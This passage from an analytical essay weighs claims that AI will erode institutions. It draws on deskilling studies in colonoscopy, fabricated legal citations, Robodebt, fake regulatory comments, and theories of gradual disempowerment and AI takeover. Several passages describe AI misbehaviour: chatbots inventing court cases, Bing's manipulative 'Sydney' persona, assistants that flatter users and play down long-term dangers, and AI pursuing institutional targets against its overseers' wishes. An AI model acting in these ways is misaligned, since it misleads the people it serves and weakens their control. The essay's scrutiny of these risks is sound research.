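4. So the more an institution uses AI, the closer it comes to destruction.

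For the second step, Hartzog and Silbey borrow the idea of an "affordance", meaning a use that an object's design invites. A coffee mug invites people to lift it to their mouths, and software that drafts a plausible ruling in ten seconds invites a judge to stop writing rulings. They apply the idea to facial recognition and automated decision systems as well as chatbots. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who admires the paper, would limit its critique to generative AI. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he says the critique fits current systems but not every kind of AI that someone might build.

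### Persisting or dissolving

Hartzog and Silbey describe two outcomes for institutions. In some passages, institutions become "ossified and delegitimized", meaning that they stop adapting and people stop believing in them. In others, they dissolve. Only the first could be a hidden collapse, since everyone would know if the courts closed. In a hidden collapse, courts still sit and agencies still send letters after losing their defining function.

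The paper connects the two by arguing that institutions can't survive if they struggle to change and lack legitimacy. This is probably its weakest step, because organisations that achieve little still last as long as somebody keeps paying for them. Trade blocs have gone on meeting for decades with few results, and rural Indian schools stayed open with half their teachers absent.

"Delegitimized" also doesn't describe a hidden loss well, because people who have stopped believing in the courts have already noticed that something is wrong. If a court ossified but kept the public's trust, the loss would be harder to notice, and nobody would be pressing for reform.

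### Whether people lose their skills

Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI damages expertise whether it is right or wrong. Staff get less practice and have less to teach their successors when it is right, and someone has to find and fix its mistakes when it is wrong. But much the same is true of a calculator or a reference book, so the argument needs evidence of how large the losses are compared with the gains.

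Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the examinations that doctors did without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 to 22.4 per cent of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years of experience.

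The study compared two periods and was not an experiment, so something else may have changed that winter. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London still advised caution about blaming AI alone.

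The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was steeper in clinics that had started with higher detection rates, which they took as a sign that even very skilled doctors are vulnerable. But chance could produce the same pattern, because a clinic that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

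A Norwegian trial found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
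| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Found before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Found with AI | Not part of the comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Found without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but almost none of it remained after adjustment for differences between patients. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The results for the experienced doctors are consistent with a small loss of skill, but hardly with one as large as in Poland.

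Both studies could be right. If Polish doctors had begun to overlook mainly the smallest growths, a study that counted only polyps of 5 mm or more would have missed the change. The doctors may also have lost no skill and only been less attentive on days when the software was off. That would still be bad for patients, but easier to fix. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Sánchez classes that evidence as a signal that needs testing.

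There is stronger evidence that AI helps while it is switched on. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic gains 8.1 points whenever it uses AI and loses 6 points, as in Poland, whenever it doesn't. If it uses AI for a share $p$ of its patients, it finds more adenomas overall when

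$$8.1\,p > 6\,(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 43 per cent. A clinic that used AI for everyone would come out well ahead even if its doctors had lost some skill. For adenomas, that is partial replacement and not collapse. The clinic would be in trouble if the software failed, and more so a generation later, when none of its doctors had ever learned to manage without it.

Hartzog and Silbey think fading skills are especially dangerous because AI can only look backwards and rarely produces an original idea. That description of AI has quickly become outdated, since AI has now proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Their argument is more convincing when it concerns facts that nobody has collected. A model can't detect that a police station's witnesses all use the same phrases unless somebody gives it their statements.

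### Invented cases in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up, and a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about such fabrications. By the end of 2025 it had more than 500 entries, many involving people without a lawyer. Charlotin said that year that new entries had risen from about two a week to two or three a day.

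Penalties have grown. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that fines and embarrassment weren't deterring people. That September, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were false.

Somebody caught every bad filing on Charlotin's list, so the list is partly evidence that courts still check. A few hundred bad filings are also a small share of the tens of millions of cases that American courts alone handle each year, though nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. The count could fall just because AI models invent fewer cases, which would make careless lawyers and careless peer reviewers harder to catch.

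AI's inventions are more worrying when they reach a ruling. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on cases that didn't exist, apparently because the husband's lawyer had drafted it. An appeals court threw the order out in June 2025. The next month, two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and both later explained that someone in their office had used AI to prepare a draft. These cases resemble the imagined one of a judge who signs unread rulings. In all three, the other side's lawyers noticed the errors, which is how courts are supposed to work, but a person without a lawyer would have been less likely to notice them.

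In Hartzog and Silbey's own hypothetical example, which involves no invented cases, a judge gives someone an unusually long sentence and explains only that a reliable AI system calculated it. They object that nobody can explain such a sentence or predict the next one, and that a factor like "takes responsibility" needs human judgment and can't be reduced to a probability.

The complaint that AI gives no explanation applies more to older scoring software than to today's models, which can write pages of reasons for any criminal sentence. But those reasons may have little to do with how the system reached its answer, and a judge can copy them without agreeing with them. A better test is whether the defendant can dispute a reason before someone who will consider the objection and has the power to change the sentence. A court could pass or fail that test whether or not it uses AI drafts.

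### Comments that nobody wrote

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation, invite public comments and respond to the important points. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules about internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million using ordinary software and made-up names.

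Generative AI makes such comments harder to spot because it can word each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model far weaker than today's to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho health-care proposal. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and in a test people couldn't tell them from real ones. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them.

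How much this matters depends on how officials use public comments. If they read them for information, ten thousand versions of one argument still count as one argument, and AI can help sort them. If they use the number of comments to measure public opinion, that number is close to worthless, though it was never a good measure. AI might help a nurse explain why a new form won't work on a busy ward, but the worst loss would be for that explanation to go unread among 50,000 comments.

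### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency automates decisions and stops checking them. The software did simple arithmetic and was not AI in today's sense, but it was the kind of automated decision system that worries Hartzog and Silbey. From 2015 the scheme compared the income that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often covered a whole year, so the scheme divided the year's income evenly across its fortnights.

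Suppose someone earned nothing for the first half of a year, claimed benefits, and then found a job that paid A$2,000 a fortnight. They earned A$26,000 that year and were entitled to every benefit payment. Averaging spreads this evenly over the year, at A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so they seem to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The agency asked them to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old, and demanded money if they couldn't.

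Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand. At its busiest, the automated scheme sent out about 20,000 letters in a week. In total, it demanded A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million.

The demands had no legal basis, because an average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law. Terry Carney, who sat on the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions, ruled against such debts in 2017. The government didn't appeal, the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, and the scheme continued.

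Throughout, an outsider would have seen a busy office recovering large sums. But for the people it wrongly pursued, debt recovery no longer served its lawful function of reclaiming money they owed. The welfare system as a whole had not collapsed, since it still paid benefits to millions of people.

Robodebt also shows that such a loss can be reversed. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was invalid, and it stopped relying on averages. In 2020 it promised to repay the money, and it later settled a class action. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. These steps could not undo all of the harm. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

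Almost all the pressure to stop Robodebt came from outside the agency, from legal aid lawyers, journalists and a court. Australia could correct the agency's automated scheme because those other institutions still worked. Hartzog and Silbey fear that AI will damage several institutions at once, and if they are right, a similar scheme could last much longer. But Robodebt gives no evidence that AI weakens all of them together.

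### Whether AI drives colleagues apart

Hartzog and Silbey's claim about relationships has the least evidence. They argue that people who turn to a chatbot instead of a colleague lose practice in handling disagreement, which an institution needs to correct itself. They also argue that AI can't take a personal risk by speaking up, because it has no job or anything else to lose. Their example of someone who did take such a risk is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and didn't report it as an attack.

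The idea is plausible, since an agency whose staff all consult the same polite software may well produce fewer whistleblowers. But the main workplace evidence offered for it is a survey of people who had received "workslop", careless AI output that a colleague had passed on as work. About half thought the sender less capable afterwards, and 42 per cent thought them less trustworthy. People would probably also think less of a colleague who sent them careless work done without AI. The survey doesn't show that recipients stopped cooperating, or that any institution worked worse as a result.

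### Whether safeguards can hold

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) think AI could make government agencies more transparent and more legitimate if three conditions are met. A human must remain accountable for every decision that AI affects. The people who use a system must be able to verify that it works. And AI must not stop an agency from faithfully carrying out the law or providing long-term stability.

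They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people treat the software as if it could bear the blame. In their view, such arrangements come from bad design and can be avoided. Officials can compare a model's inputs with its outputs, so they don't need to know how it works inside. If software lists the points on which two documents disagree, a person can read both documents and check the list.

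Hartzog and Silbey, however, discuss the three conditions and reply that such rules get watered down wherever people are under pressure to finish quickly. They argue that checking often takes nearly as long as doing the work, and that an agency that bought software to save time has little reason to pay for it. Robodebt supports their argument, because anyone could have checked its sums by hand, and the agency still ran it for four years. So does a trial in Sánchez's review, in which mistaken AI advice misled even doctors trained to use AI.

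Hartzog and Silbey go beyond the evidence when they say that AI will damage institutions "even in its most optimal deployments". In large trials of cancer screening, AI improved detection while doctors stayed in charge. Hartzog and Silbey also propose safeguards, including outright bans on facial recognition surveillance and on the bulk sale of personal data. If a ban can survive commercial pressure, some other strict rules presumably can too. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026), in *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, discuss this tension between a drastic diagnosis and modest remedies, as well as the case for building AI tools for particular institutions. If a tool built for one court could be safe there, then it is careless use of general-purpose AI that destroys institutions, which is a narrower claim than the title of Hartzog and Silbey's paper makes.

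The paper itself gives an example of an institution that resisted. Commercial legal databases once offered law schools cheap access on condition that they trained students to use the product. Law schools responded by building free public databases, some of which are now standard sources.

Schmitz and Bryson are less optimistic about stability. Officials with different consciences interpret vague rules differently, and some will question an order or leak it. If an agency replaces many of them with one AI system, it may carry out the law more consistently but lose the ability to resist a government that wants to do something terrible. Checking individual decisions would not reveal this loss, because each could be correct under the law as it stood.

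### Compared with what?

In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, with accountable courts and free inquiry, rather than with the ones that exist. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, but they don't examine how bad things were or whether AI might help.

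Perlman's main example is people who can't afford a lawyer. Flawed help from a chatbot is worse than a competent lawyer but may be better than having no help, as many people do now. The United States came last among 47 wealthy countries for affordable and accessible civil justice, according to Law360's *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap*. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that more than 70 per cent of American debt-collection lawsuits ended in default judgments, which usually means that the person sued never responded. In those cases the court followed its rules and issued a valid order, but nobody weighed the claim. If weighing claims is the defining function of a court, courts had already stopped performing it in many debt cases before ChatGPT existed.

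There is still little good evidence on whether AI gets such people better results. In 2025 NBC News reported on Lynn White, a California tenant who used chatbots to overturn an eviction after losing with a lawyer's help. Journalists seek out successes like hers and Charlotin's list collects failures, so neither shows how often AI helps. A fair test would randomly offer AI help to some people with similar cases and compare the outcomes, including how many people lost because they trusted bad advice.

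More people filing their own cases wouldn't be enough to show a benefit. If filings go up 20 per cent and the number of judges doesn't, each case gets about a sixth less of a judge's time. Debt collectors can use AI as well, and they file far more lawsuits than the people they sue. Chatbots would help most if they got defendants to respond at all, since even a clumsy letter gives the court something to consider.

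### A house already on fire

In an April 2026 review for Jotwell, the law professor Paul Horwitz finds Perlman's question fair but somewhat beside the point. Horwitz thinks the paper's strength is its focus on the roles and shared rules that hold institutions together, rather than on what institutions produce. But Horwitz thinks these roles and rules were already weakening, which makes AI "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". One of Horwitz's examples is from 2020, when reporters at the *New York Times* objected to how its separate opinion section was run, and the publisher gave way to them.

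Hartzog and Silbey themselves draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam, whose finding that Americans began to withdraw from clubs, committees and local politics in the 1960s supports the idea of an earlier decline. An earlier decline makes AI's share of the blame harder to work out. If public trust in courts had been falling by one point a year before 2022 and has fallen by two points a year since, AI can explain at most half of the recent fall, because the other half would have happened anyway. Comparing only 2022 with 2026 would make AI look responsible for all of it.

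Even if AI only speeds up damage that is already under way, it can destroy an institution that would otherwise have been saved. Horwitz points out that Perlman wants to weigh the harms and benefits of each use of AI, while Hartzog and Silbey in effect treat the danger as so great and so hard to reverse that society shouldn't wait for proof. Perlman's approach makes sense for one tool in one office, if people outside the office can find the tool's mistakes and have them corrected, as they eventually did with Robodebt. The case for caution is much stronger when the agency, the tribunal that hears appeals against it and the claimant's legal adviser all rely on the same model, because they then tend to miss the same mistakes.

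## Whether economies and states could keep running but stop serving people

Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to make institutions worse at their work, but a more sweeping argument assumes that AI will do the work very well. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI took over most of these roles, the economy could keep growing and the country could keep its parliament and ministries, but companies and officials would have little reason to care what people need.

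Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave this process its name in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think it could become permanent, and could even end in human extinction, without any AI system setting out to seize power. No country yet runs without human labour, so their case rests mainly on reasoning and historical comparisons.

### The argument in six steps

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

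1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They do it deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and they do it without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
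5. The systems affect one another, so people who lose influence over one find it harder to keep influence over the rest.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. A café sells coffee to people who have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Strikes are also effective because employers need people's work. If an employer could replace the strikers with software overnight, a strike would achieve very little.

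Economies and states could stop serving people without anyone wanting that to happen. A company that has a person check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its army may fear a neighbour that has automated its own. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to buy AI.

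Culture is the least obvious of the three systems. In the past, a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep it in circulation without any followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Journalists and users wrote about it, their writing became training data, and models from other companies now adopt the same personality when lightly prompted.

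The fifth step is that replacing lost wages with government payments might not be enough. If wages disappeared, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but people would then rely for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

People could become richer than they are today but have less and less say in what the economy produces or the government does. In a worse outcome, AI companies could outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, even though GDP is higher than ever.

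### A government that lives on AI revenue

Suppose a government cares only about its revenue and about staying in power. It is deciding whether to fund schools that cost $c$. The schools raise people's incomes by $\Delta y$, of which the government collects a share $t$ in tax. Refusing to fund them would also cost the rulers something, in lost votes, strikes or riots. Call that cost $v$, in the same units. The government funds the schools if

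$$t\,\Delta y + v > c.$$

Suppose the schools cost 10 billion and raise incomes by 30 billion, and the tax rate is 40 per cent. The government gets back 12 billion in tax, so it funds the schools even if nobody would protest. Now suppose that AI does nearly all paid work, so schooling raises incomes by only 2 billion and tax revenue by 0.8 billion. The government then funds the schools only if $v$ is above the remaining 9.2 billion.

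The government in the example may well be able to afford schools, but it could be ten times richer than before and still have no financial reason to spend any of the money on them. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a virtuous cycle in which AI makes the economy grow, growth brings in more tax without higher rates, and governments spend the money on public goods. That is a good reason to think governments will have the money.

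Everything then depends on $v$, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce too. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. A government with automated weapons and surveillance could stop most protests before they began.

### What happened in oil-rich states

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its people. The theory is that such a government can ignore most of its citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and a few powerful families. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, applies the theory to AI and urges governments to pass the tax while they still have an incentive to. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for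 Saudi Arabia and Oman.

Oman is one of the best counterexamples to a simple version of the theory. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared it with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocrat for decades, and both earned a little over $8,000 a person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion. In the example's terms, $v$ was high in Oman and low in Equatorial Guinea.

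Researchers who compare countries disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, some of them since 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm appears only from the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields whose profits had mostly gone to foreign companies. Their reply is reasonable because the theory concerns money that reaches the government. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

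Some doubts about the resource curse concern manufacturing rather than how governments treat their people. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, says that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the claim that oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing. Even if that is right, a government could ignore its people while the country's factories thrive.

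Norway is the usual example of a country that handled oil well, with a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that also compares AI to oil, objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways to show that good institutions explain why Norway did better. The comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea has the same weakness, though their oil incomes were similar.

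On this evidence, income that doesn't come from citizens makes neglect possible but not inevitable, and much depends on what the rulers have to fear when the money arrives. That is somewhat reassuring for established democracies, but Norway still needs taxpayers because only about 30 per cent of its government revenue comes from oil. Even the harshest oil state needs people to staff its offices and army. No country has yet had a government that needs hardly anyone, so these cases can't show how such a government would treat its citizens.

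Many governments might never receive much AI revenue. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that countries that host AI companies or data centres can often capture the profits more easily than countries that import AI services. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) suggests that importers could still raise revenue by taxing domestic spending on AI. This tax is harder to avoid than one on each unit of text a model processes, although AI companies could still shift where they record their profits. If such taxes failed, an importing country would lose its income from wages and get little in return, and its government might be unable to pay for schools even if it cared a great deal about its people.

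### Sudden, cumulative and hidden catastrophe

Writers on catastrophic AI risk usually describe a sudden event, such as an extremely capable system that escapes control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive type and contrasts it with an accumulative type, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event brings it down. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has ruined public debate, and household devices are full of security holes. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, and markets crash, riots spread and wars break out. Any one of these problems might have been manageable, but together they leave no government able to organise a recovery.

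Gradual disempowerment resembles the accumulative type in its slow start, but it needs no final disaster.

| | Decisive | Accumulative | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | One extremely capable AI system | Many smaller harms from many systems | AI replaces people in ordinary work |
| How it ends | Sudden catastrophe | A shock brings down weakened systems | People have lost control for good |
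| What people notice first | The catastrophe | A series of apparently separate problems | Perhaps only growth and better services |

The world before the blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario is like Victoria's ageing mountain ash forest, whose collapse will be obvious when it happens. Gradual disempowerment is more like a patch of regrowth that is still mistaken for the old forest. Of the two, only gradual disempowerment could end in a collapse that stays hidden.

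The categories can overlap. For example, a government that no longer needs its people might neglect the power grid in poor districts, and a society whose members can't influence anything would have trouble recovering from a blackout. The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "accumulative" for a wider group of risks that includes mass unemployment and people's growing dependence on AI.

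### Owners and their AI advisers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that people could stop earning wages and still own everything. If AI systems earn no wages, he points out, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily and give the money to people. Davidson agrees that states would have less reason to serve ordinary citizens, but he expects a small number of owners, executives and officials to end up with power, rather than humans losing it altogether.

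In an online reply, Kulveit argued that formal power often stops being real power. British tax officials still collect money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. Another reader objected that kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. Parliament's side fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him, and James II lost his throne when he tried to rule without Parliament. The history of the monarchy is therefore better evidence that people can keep a title after losing power than that they can lose power without a fight.

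Property rights also depend on government enforcement, and people without wages would have more to lose if it failed. A worker who is robbed of their savings can rebuild them from wages, but a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry. In a fully automated economy, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

This disagreement matters less for ordinary citizens than it may seem to, because both sides think that most people could lose their influence. They disagree about whether the last few powerful people would lose theirs too. If Davidson is right, the captured state would work very well for the people who control it, whereas if Kulveit is right, it would work for no human at all. A family that can no longer get a doctor's appointment would be in much the same position either way, although a captured state would have identifiable people in charge whom others could try to persuade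 or remove.

Davidson's other main objection is that AI which follows its users' wishes would defend their interests. A president or a chief executive could ask a truthful and very capable assistant whether they were about to lose control, and what to do about it. Only a few countries and companies are in the lead, so their leaders should be able to make a deal. Davidson guesses that a future in which AI does what its users want but all humans lose power anyway is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

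Kulveit replied that much of this AI will serve institutions, not individuals. A tax office's software would presumably help the tax office meet its targets, even if the minister in charge and most taxpayers wanted something else. Davidson asked why the minister wouldn't notice and change the software's instructions. The answer probably depends on whether ministers still understand what their departments do.

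Owners and voters might also choose advisers that tell them what they want to hear. Davidson sketches how this could happen in a world with about twenty leading AI companies. Companies sell assistants that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers, people adopt beliefs that excuse their behavior, and those who insist on the truth fall behind because they use less AI. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected. It could happen without AI seeking power, but large numbers of people would have to ignore good advice for years.

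*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an empirical study of how people use AI models, looks for a smaller version of the problem in individual conversations. It counts deference to a chatbot as disempowerment only when it distorts the person's picture of reality, value judgments or actions. The study links such cases to Kulveit's argument through competition, since teams of people and AI could win business with work that no longer reflects what the people care about. It describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything that happens in one person's chats.

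### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit on sociological grounds. In their accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse, and societies slide towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Jedlička argues that people who see AI as a threat form movements and change laws, sometimes before the technology arrives. Fear of AI could change events whether or not it is well founded, just as a bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is failing. Jedlička is not entirely reassured by this, because the resulting conflict could itself be very disruptive.

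Some research on politics supports this view. Scholars used to assume that voters respond to automation only after losing their jobs, and then ask for compensation. According to *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, citizens also have preferences about the speed and direction of technological change. People can therefore object while they still have jobs, when their objections have the most influence.

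*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It predicts that institutions will treat human judgment as slow and expensive and gradually remove it, leaving people with votes and formal authority but no real power. Like Hartzog and Silbey, it doubts that oversight rules can withstand the pressure to save money. That pressure explains why a government might want to bypass its voters, but it doesn't explain why they would keep re-electing that government.

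Governments have kept serving several groups after coming to need them less. Farming employed about two in five American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than one in fifty today, but farmers still receive large subsidies. The United States stopped conscripting soldiers in 1973, and its spending on health and pensions has grown greatly since. Retired people do little paid work, but in many democracies they receive more public money than any other group. In the school example, $t\,\Delta y$ is close to zero for a pensioner, but $v$ is high because pensioners vote.

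These are serious counterexamples to the idea that governments serve only those they need. But former farm workers found other jobs, and most workers support pensions because they expect to retire. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas AI could eventually do nearly all work. No one yet has evidence on whether votes alone could then protect a whole population. So far, votes have protected minorities that a majority made up of working people was willing to support.

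Davidson also thinks a slow problem gives people time to study it and respond, probably with AI's help. This is persuasive for the early stages, but less so if people's means of responding also weaken, as they would if surveillance made protest futile or most people got their news from a chatbot that never mentioned the problem.

### No agreed threshold

A claim of collapse needs a threshold, and nobody has proposed one here. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which human influence becomes "critically compromised" as a question for future research. Kasirzadeh says the values of the critical thresholds are outside the paper's scope. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) express the danger as the gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure.

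They do define permanent disempowerment in words, as people losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of getting it back, even if they are alive and prosperous. Delegating decisions to AI does not meet this definition by itself. A government that lets AI run its benefits office still has control if ministers can change the rules or replace the system with people who know how to do the job. The definition makes the claim easier to argue about because the argument can focus on whether those options still exist.

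One recent model goes further and defines an index, though only for a single person who takes advice from an AI. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), the loss at time $t$ is

$$D_t = V_{\text{alone}} - E[V_t],$$

where $V_{\text{alone}}$ is what the person could have achieved without the AI and $E[V_t]$ is what they can expect to achieve with it. The model judges both by the goals the person had at the start. Otherwise an AI that talked someone into wanting very little would appear to have done no harm. The same approach would be hard to apply to a country, because its citizens never agreed on a single set of goals, and over several decades they have good reasons to change their minds.

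Without a threshold, almost any evidence can fit the theory. Rising wages might mean that people are safe, but Kulveit and colleagues include a model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse. The argument could still be right, but this ambiguity should limit anyone's confidence that the process has begun.

### A function or a by-product

Kulveit and colleagues describe states' apparent service to human needs as "a byproduct of their dependence on human participation and support". If they are right, a state could stop serving people without losing its defining function. A state that controls its territory and enforces its laws is still a state when it treats its people badly. Equatorial Guinea's government, for example, treats its people badly, but the country is still a member of the United Nations.

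Theories of function disagree about this case, as they do about courts and universities. If an institution's function is whatever explains why people built and copied it, that function may not have been to serve people. Agustina Paglayan has found that many governments expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts because they wanted obedient citizens. A government that could enforce obedience with robot police might close such schools without giving up anything they were originally for. But if a state's function is the good that justifies its power, such as security and justice for the people who live there, a state that abandoned those people would have lost its function completely.

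Democracy is a clearer case. Rulers may have extended the vote because they needed soldiers and taxes, but later generations wrote and copied constitutions so that voters could remove a bad government. That ability is now part of what makes a country a democracy. If elections continued but no longer affected what the government did, the democracy would have collapsed, even if public services still worked and everyone received a generous income.

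Some people might accept that trade. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is wiser than human leaders and really on people's side. A voter could reasonably prefer an honest and competent AI administration to a corrupt human one. But if it turned out to be neither honest nor competent, voters who had given up the power to remove it would have no remedy.

The word "collapse" fits an economy least well. Nobody founded the economy for a purpose, and if data centres and automated factories traded mainly with each other, there would still be an economy, and its GDP would be rising. It would have stopped providing a service to people, but that service is not what makes it an economy. For someone who could no longer afford food, this would still be much worse than the collapse of most institutions.

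## How a hidden loss of function could be measured

GDP measures how much an economy produces, regardless of who benefits. Many official statistics have a similar weakness because they count activity, such as cases closed, papers published or calls answered, and AI makes it easy to produce more of it.

The helpline of America's Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, served 68 million callers in the 2025 financial year, 65 per cent more than the year before. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, found the agency's figures accurate. But the agency counts callers as "served" even if they dealt only with automation, which it had expanded with an AI chatbot. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000, which more than accounts for the increase. Staff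 spoke to about 33 million callers, apparently fewer than the year before.

The audit has much less information on whether callers got what they needed. Of the callers who answered a survey after speaking to staff, 87 per cent said the first call had resolved their problem. The agency doesn't offer this survey to people who speak only to the chatbot. About 25 million other calls ended without any service.

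The Social Security Administration (2025) announced that it had "clearly improved" its telephone service, where the average wait fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September. That average counts anyone who accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes. If three callers in four accept one and the fourth holds for 20 minutes, the average is 5 minutes. In September the average callback took about an hour, down from two and a half hours in January, and people who stayed on hold also waited much less than before. The service did get faster, but none of these times measures whether a call solved the caller's problem.

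### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the familiar version, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

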